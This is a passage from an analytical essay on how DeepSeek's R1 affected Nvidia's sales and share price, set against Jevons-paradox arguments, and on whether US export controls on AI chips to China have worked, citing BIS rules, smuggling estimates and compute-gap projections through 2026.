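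The paradox holds only if use grows by a larger factor than the cost per unit falls. Suppose a company runs 1,000 AI tasks a day at $1 of chip time each, spending $1,000. If the cost per task drops to 10 cents, the company would spend $500 a day on 5,000 tasks or $2,000 on 20,000. Its spending rises only if it runs more than 10,000 tasks a day.

Economists describe this with the price elasticity of demand, $\varepsilon$. If cutting the cost by a factor of $k$ multiplies use by $k^{\varepsilon}$, then

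$$\frac{\text{new spending}}{\text{old spending}} = k^{\varepsilon - 1},$$

which is greater than 1 only when $\varepsilon$ is greater than 1. In the example, 5,000 tasks correspond to an elasticity of about 0.7 and 20,000 tasks to about 1.3. R1's price per token was about a twenty-seventh of o1's. If all AI had become cheaper by that factor, use would have had to grow 27-fold just to keep spending level, so the investors' worry was not absurd.

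Amodei expects companies to spend the savings on better models, so his argument does not depend on an increase in users. In his example, a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40%, and a $100 million model solves 60%. If a new method halves costs, a company can reach 60% for $50 million, or spend the full $100 million and reach about 66% if the pattern holds. Amodei writes that companies choose the better model and usually raise their budgets too, because more capable systems are so valuable.

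This argument, too, holds only if the extra six points are worth another $50 million to the company and somebody provides the money. *DeepSeek made it even harder for US AI companies*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Amodei's account has worrying implications for firms like his own. A laboratory that spends every saving on its next model keeps none of it as profit. Nvidia earns money from each round of training, but only while investors or customers are willing to fund the laboratories.

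### Nvidia's sales and share price since

Nvidia's sales kept growing. The figures below come from Nvidia and Taboga, except the first, which is calculated from the growth rate Nvidia reported a year later.

| Quarter ending | Nvidia's revenue |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | about $35 billion |
| April 2025 | $44 billion |
| October 2025 | $57.0 billion |
| April 2026 | $82 billion |
| July 2026 | $96.2 billion |
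| October 2026 | $115.8 billion |

Nvidia's revenue more than tripled in two years. Data centres brought in $107.6 billion of the latest total, more than twice as much as a year earlier, so customers were investing far more in AI hardware. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, rose from 73.4% to 74.8% over the same year, and buyers had evidently not forced it to cut its prices. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports that the company expected revenue of about $130 billion in the following quarter.

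People also used far more AI. Taboga estimates that traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes users' requests to hundreds of models, grew about 109-fold, from 0.53 trillion tokens a week at R1's release to 58 trillion in July 2026. The share going to closed models from the four leading American laboratories fell from 64% to 23%, but even their use grew almost 40-fold. Taboga calls the combination of cheaper tokens and rising chip sales "Jevons paradox in practice".

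The growth in sales contradicts the prediction that laboratories would buy fewer chips, but it is weaker evidence for the Jevons paradox, which requires that lower costs caused the growth. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) find that agents, which carry out tasks in many steps using other software, went from almost none of OpenRouter's tokens in 2024 to about half by April 2026, though they estimate that OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's AI traffic. Much of the new demand therefore came from a kind of work that earlier models did badly. Better models helped make this work possible and low prices helped make it affordable, so the growth fits Amodei's argument at least as well as Jevons's.

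Nvidia's market value has been much less steady than its sales. In early October 2026 the company was worth close to $6 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia on Verge of Becoming First Company With $6 Trillion Market Value* (2026). On 5 November the shares fell 9.26%, their worst day since January 2025, according to Sen (2026) in *Nvidia stock crashes 9% in worst fall since DeepSeek shock*. After the company's founder, Jensen Huang, stepped down as chief executive, the shares fell 23% over the week ending 20 November, according to Phillips (2026) in *Nvidia Stock Just Lost $900 Billion in Its Worst Week Since 2008*.

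A 23% loss of $900 billion implies that Nvidia was left worth about $3.0 trillion. That is less than it was worth on the Friday before the DeepSeek fall, even though its latest reported quarterly revenue was more than three times as high. *Nvidia Market Cap Adds Almost $1Trln After Huang's Return* (2026), from a Russian state outlet, reports that the company regained more than $950 billion in market value in a single day when Huang returned. *Nvidia Shares Lose 26% Through Nov. 28 as Market Reassesses Valuation* (2026), from EconoTimes, reports that the shares were still down 26% for the month on 28 November.

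### Whether the sellers were wrong

Nvidia's later growth does not by itself show that the sellers of January 2025 were irrational. If there was a one-in-three chance that profits would halve, a 17% fall was reasonable even though profits kept rising. The price before the fall also reflected high expectations of growth, since the shares had gained 239% in 2023 and 171% in 2024. As November 2026 showed, a company can double its revenue in a year and still lose a quarter of its value in a month. To show that the sellers were wrong, one would have to know what growth they expected and how likely a slump was.

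A better case against the investors who sold uses only what they could have known at the time. DeepSeek's report stated the limits of its cost figure. Meta had access to that report, and a month after it was published, the company still planned to spend up to $65 billion. Cantor and Amodei also objected within days, before they could know Nvidia's later sales. On this evidence, Nvidia's shares probably fell too far. But in January 2025 nobody could be sure that demand would grow faster than costs fell, so some drop in the share price was defensible.

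### The comparison with Kimi K3

If investors sold Nvidia's stock because R1 was cheap, an equally good Chinese model that wasn't cheap should have hurt Nvidia's shares less. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released a model close to that description, Kimi K3, on 16 July 2026. K3 came third on an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and Moonshot planned to publish its weights. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens, half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But K3 used a lot of tokens, so running the whole set of tests cost only 29% less than with Sol ($2,437 compared with $3,443).

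Taboga compared share prices around the two releases:

| | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| MiniMax | no data | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | no data | −35.1% |

The broad indices moved almost identically, but different companies took the losses. Zhipu and MiniMax are Chinese AI laboratories, and Zhipu had the highest-scoring open-weight model until K3 arrived. Taboga concludes that investors treated R1 as news about how much computing AI needs, and K3 as news that one more company could supply a top model at roughly the going price. News of another supplier is worst for laboratories that sell similar models and little else. Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop open-weight models but have other large businesses,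 lost only 0.7% and 1.3%.

K3 also gave investors little reason to expect lower demand for chips. Within days of the release, Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers because it did not have enough computing capacity to serve them.

Taboga warns against treating any of these figures as the effect of a model's release. Both periods fell in an earnings season, when companies publish results that move their shares. In July 2026 investors were also revaluing semiconductor companies generally, and the war between the United States and Iran had escalated again. Such news can raise prices as well as lower them, so the models may have lowered share prices by more than the falls show. The choice of dates is also somewhat arbitrary.

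By July 2026, investors had also seen Nvidia's sales grow for eighteen months after R1. They might have sold fewer Nvidia shares that month even if K3 had been as cheap as R1, so the smaller fall only modestly supports the view that R1's low cost caused the larger one in January 2025.

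## What DeepSeek's success showed about export controls

When R1 came out, the United States had been restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China for more than two years. A Chinese company had still matched o1, so many people concluded that the restrictions had failed. Whether that follows depends on which rules applied when DeepSeek bought its chips.

### The rules DeepSeek worked under

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports, issued the first broad controls on AI chips in October 2022. They applied only to chips that exceeded both a limit on computing speed and a limit on how fast the chip could exchange data with other chips. BIS measures computing speed as "total processing performance" (TPP), which is the trillions of operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H100 does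 about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800, compared with the limit of 4,800.

Nvidia got around the rule by slowing the H800's links enough to stay under the limit on link speed, as Amodei explained to ChinaTalk. BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the link-speed test, and the new rule took effect on 17 November, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*. Nvidia then designed the H20, which is much slower than the H100 but has more memory, so it is poor for training models but good for running them.

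| Chip | TPP | Link speed | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 GB/s | Barred from October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 GB/s | Legal until late 2023 |
| H20 | 2,400 | 900 GB/s | Legal when R1 came out |

A ban stops new sales, but chips already in China keep working for years. High-Flyer bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, before any restrictions, and DeepSeek probably bought its H800s while they were legal. It was still training V3 on them a year after the 2023 rule banned their sale. Patel and colleagues call this lag the key to how DeepSeek got so many chips. R1 is therefore good evidence that the 2022 rule had a loophole, but weak evidence about the 2023 rule. Because of the lag, defenders of the controls also could not yet point to much that the 2023 rule had prevented.

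### Amodei's case for stricter controls

Amodei published his essay on 29 January 2025, two days after Nvidia's shares fell. He argues that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" will take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars to build, and will most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. In his view, DeepSeek's efficiency does not change this, because companies spend what they save on better models. He expects several American companies to have the chips. He argues that China cannot make competitive ones in time, so it would have to get them from abroad, and that only well-enforced export controls can prevent this.

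If China gets millions of chips, Amodei expects a "bipolar" world in which both countries have very powerful AI. He thinks China could then pull ahead, because it could direct more talent and money to military uses. Otherwise, he expects a "unipolar" world for a while, in which only the United States and its allies have such systems. AI can help build better AI, so a temporary lead might become a lasting one. He told ChinaTalk that two years was about the largest lead he could imagine, and that American companies might spend six months of it making their systems safe.

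He denies that DeepSeek's chips show the controls had failed. The company had an estimated 50,000 Hopper chips, within a factor of two or three of the number at the major American laboratories, so he finds it unsurprising that good engineers there built a good model. He also points to the mix of chips, which included H20s that were still legal, H800s that Nvidia had probably shipped before the ban, and H100s that had very likely been smuggled. If the controls did nothing, he argues, DeepSeek would have bought only H100s. He adds that nobody designed the controls to stop a few tens of thousands of chips. He says a smuggler can hide $1 billion of trade, but $10 billion is hard to hide and $100 billion is harder.

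Anthropic sells models that compete with DeepSeek's, so it gains when a Chinese rival cannot get chips. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* unkindly describes the Anthropic CEO's position as a preference for living under all-powerful AI that is American-owned rather than Chinese-owned. Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to check his premises, and by late 2026 it was possible to check several of them.

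In the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a commenter objected that China could steal the first very powerful models almost immediately. Amodei told ChinaTalk that keeping them from a state for two years would be "quite challenging" and that running a stolen model is not that difficult. But running millions of copies still takes a great many chips, so theft weakens Amodei's argument for export controls less than it first seems to.

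### The case against the controls

Liu and Widder found that Chinese state media claimed the controls had failed. A more interesting argument is that scarcity made DeepSeek efficient, but the evidence only partly supports it. The company's engineers did have to work around the H800's slow links, but that work mostly recovered speed that an H100 would have had without it. The largest saving came from the mixture-of-experts design, which lowers costs on any chip.

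In a July 2024 interview, Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder and chief executive, said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Sanderson and colleagues quote the remark. It is more credible than most of what people said later because he made it six months before R1 drew his company into the political argument over the controls.

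Nvidia has a different argument: when America sells fewer chips to China, Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, gains customers. On this view, the controls help build the industry that will one day make them useless, and the United States would do better to keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware. Nvidia would earn a lot of money from this policy. When ChinaTalk's host put the argument to Amodei, he conceded that China would probably catch up in 10 to 15 years, but called that "almost irrelevant" because he believed the years that matter end by 2030.

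Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, gave the argument some support in a June 2025 interview. Lim (2025), in *China can shrug off U.S. tech controls, thanks to open-source design*, reported that Ren was confident open-source software and new ways of packaging chips would make up for the restrictions. The interview ran on the front page of the People's Daily, according to Schneider (2025) in *Huawei Founder on US v China and Basic Research*. But Ren also warned in it that without basic research "we'll never catch up with the U.S."

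Huawei's AI chip output in 2026 seems to be limited more by manufacturing capacity than by demand. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips this year against Nvidia's 6 million, and that its flagship has about a seventh of the computing speed of Nvidia's B300. Together, these estimates imply that Huawei will produce roughly a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030, partly because export controls also keep the best chipmaking machines out of China. In September, Huawei shelved plans to sell its AI systems worldwide because it could not meet demand at home, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). More orders would do little to raise Huawei's output in the short run, though they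 could pay for factories that raise it later.

Sanderson and colleagues make the best case that export controls cannot prevent near-frontier models. They separate improvements in algorithms into those that help at any scale and those that help only with a lot of computing power. In experiments with small language models, the methods that help at any scale together cut the computation needed for the same performance by a factor of up to 3.5, while the methods that depend on scale made the smallest models worse. A country short of chips can therefore keep improving its models.

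But they class mixture of experts as an advance that depends on scale. If they are right, DeepSeek could make V3's largest saving only because it had thousands of good chips, which the 2022 rule had allowed. They accept that controls could slow such advances, and that these are often the largest. Amodei never said that controls would stop China from building a model like V3. Much of the dispute is therefore about the purpose of the controls.

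### What Washington did next

American policy followed Amodei's advice only briefly. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell H20s to China, which stopped the sales. By August the administration was allowing them again in return for 15% of the revenue. Schneider (2025), in *EMERGENCY POD*, discussed this deal with two chip specialists and asked them why China was talking as if it did not want the chips.

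The government went further in January 2026, when BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for licences to export Nvidia's H200 with case-by-case review. The H200 computes as fast as the H100 and has more and faster memory, so Nvidia now had a real chance of getting permission to sell China a better chip than the one Washington had banned in 2022. The seller has to certify that American customers will not wait longer as a result, and its shipments to China may not exceed half of what it ships for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory has to test samples before export.

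In May, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that they needed licences for chips going to companies headquartered in China, wherever the buyer was located. Chinese companies could still rent time abroad on chips that foreign firms owned. In November, BIS (2026) issued an interim rule to stop companies from avoiding the restrictions this way, and it took effect on 19 November.

Under the rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to give Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP in total. BIS also thinks that chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil too often end up elsewhere, so the rule requires a licence to ship them there unless the buyer is American-owned.

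Twelve million TPP is equivalent to about 760 H100s or H800s. DeepSeek used 512 H800s for R1's reinforcement learning, so Chinese customers could still rent enough chips at one site to repeat that step. V3's pretraining, which took under two months on 2,048 chips, would take almost five months on 760. The threshold seems low enough to hinder large training runs, but it would not prevent another R1 if the developer already had a base model.

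### Whether smugglers could move $10 billion of chips

*DeepSeek Unmasked*, an April 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, found that DeepSeek appeared to use tens of thousands of export-restricted Nvidia chips, had probably distilled American models, and sent Americans' data to China. The committee also asked Nvidia for details of its sales in Asia. Nvidia replied that it followed the government's directions "to the letter".

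Both statements could be true, because the H800 was restricted by 2025 but legal when Nvidia sold it, and the government had restricted the H20 only that month. A count of chips that are restricted now is therefore weak evidence of how many were smuggled. The committee's report gave the suspicion of smuggling more political weight but added little evidence about the scale of any smuggling.

Better evidence came at the end of 2026, mostly from SemiAnalysis. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) estimated that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China, excluding models Nvidia designed to comply with the rules. If that figure includes power for servers and cooling, it corresponds to about 1.1 million H100s at roughly 1.4 kilowatts each, or a smaller number of newer chips. SemiAnalysis sells the database behind the estimate, so outsiders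 cannot easily check it.

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) starts from public trade figures in which China reports importing 75 times more servers from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports sending to China. The figures differ because China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it went first. A Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia therefore counts as trade between the two only in China's figures.

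The customs category includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell, so the mismatch alone proves nothing. Nanos and colleagues rely on price instead. Servers that reached China from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far too much for ordinary machines. They conclude that at least $11 billion of AI hardware took such routes in 2026. At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, that is roughly 220,000 chips, well below the number implied by the 1.5-gigawatt estimate, although that estimate is not limited to one year. The prices are good evidence that many of these servers contained AI chips, but they don't show which chips these were or which sales broke the law.

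If the $11 billion figure is even roughly right, Amodei was too optimistic about smuggling. He may have been right that trade on this scale is hard to hide, since it shows up in published statistics, but nobody stopped it for most of the year. He could fairly answer that he was defending "well-enforced" controls and that these were not well enforced. But that makes his claim hard to test, because any chip that gets through can be blamed on poor enforcement rather than on the policy.

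Chinese companies also get around the controls by renting chips remotely. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. One company in Singapore, Megaspeed, bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese firms. Amodei had told ChinaTalk that renting worried him less, because the United States can cut off access at once but cannot take back a chip. He added that renting would have to stop eventually, at least on a large scale.

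### How large the gap in computing power is

The gap that Amodei wanted exists despite the leaks, and it is widest when the comparison leaves out foreign chips. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite photographs to count the cooling units at Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, worked out how much power the buildings could use, and estimated how many Huawei chips that would run. Their estimate was equivalent to 81,000 H100s (90% range 36,000 to 141,000), or about 7% (3% to 12%) of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Horinger is probably among the largest sites in China, but comparing two sites doesn't show the ratio between the two countries' total computing power. The estimate also excludes Nvidia chips elsewhere in China and whatever Chinese companies rent abroad.

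China does not seem to be short of buildings or electricity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts over 24 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds in China and 56 in the United States. The American total is a little over twice the Chinese one, a far smaller gap than any estimate of the gap in AI computing, so chips are the likelier bottleneck.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) compares all the computing power installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese firms, including what they rent. It models two policies. Under the looser one, Chinese companies rent American computing power through large American cloud providers. Under the stricter one, the government stops smuggling and unlicensed renting and withdraws the H200 licences. The figures show how many times more computing power the United States would have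 than Chinese firms under each policy.

| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if China's chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Stricter | 12 | 17 | 5 |

The table can be used to test Nvidia's argument. If strict controls make Chinese chip production grow rapidly and loose ones hold it back, the gap in 2030 is fivefold under either policy, and strict controls give a larger lead only in the years before. If Chinese production grows at the same rate either way, strict controls leave a much larger gap in 2030 as well. Amodei's dates for very powerful AI therefore matter a great deal. If it arrives by 2027, strict controls do better in both cases, but if it takes until the 2030s, Nvidia's argument is much stronger. Rhodium Group thinks that AI able to build its own successors without people may be near but is not yet possible, and expects Washington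 to settle somewhere between the two policies. Its projections rest on guesses about smuggling and factory output, which nobody can observe directly.

The US lead in chips has not yet produced a comparable lead in models. Amodei called early 2025 a "crossover point", when several companies could make good reasoning models because nobody had spent much on the new kind of training. He expected it to end quickly. Eighteen months later, Moonshot's Kimi K3 came third on Artificial Analysis's index. Rented chips, smuggled chips and distillation may each explain part of that result, so it does not show how Chinese laboratories would do under effective controls.

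The laboratories themselves are short of computing power. *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang* (Leong, 2026) reported in December 2026 that Moonshot and DeepSeek had more money than computing power to spend it on. Liang had said something similar before R1 existed.
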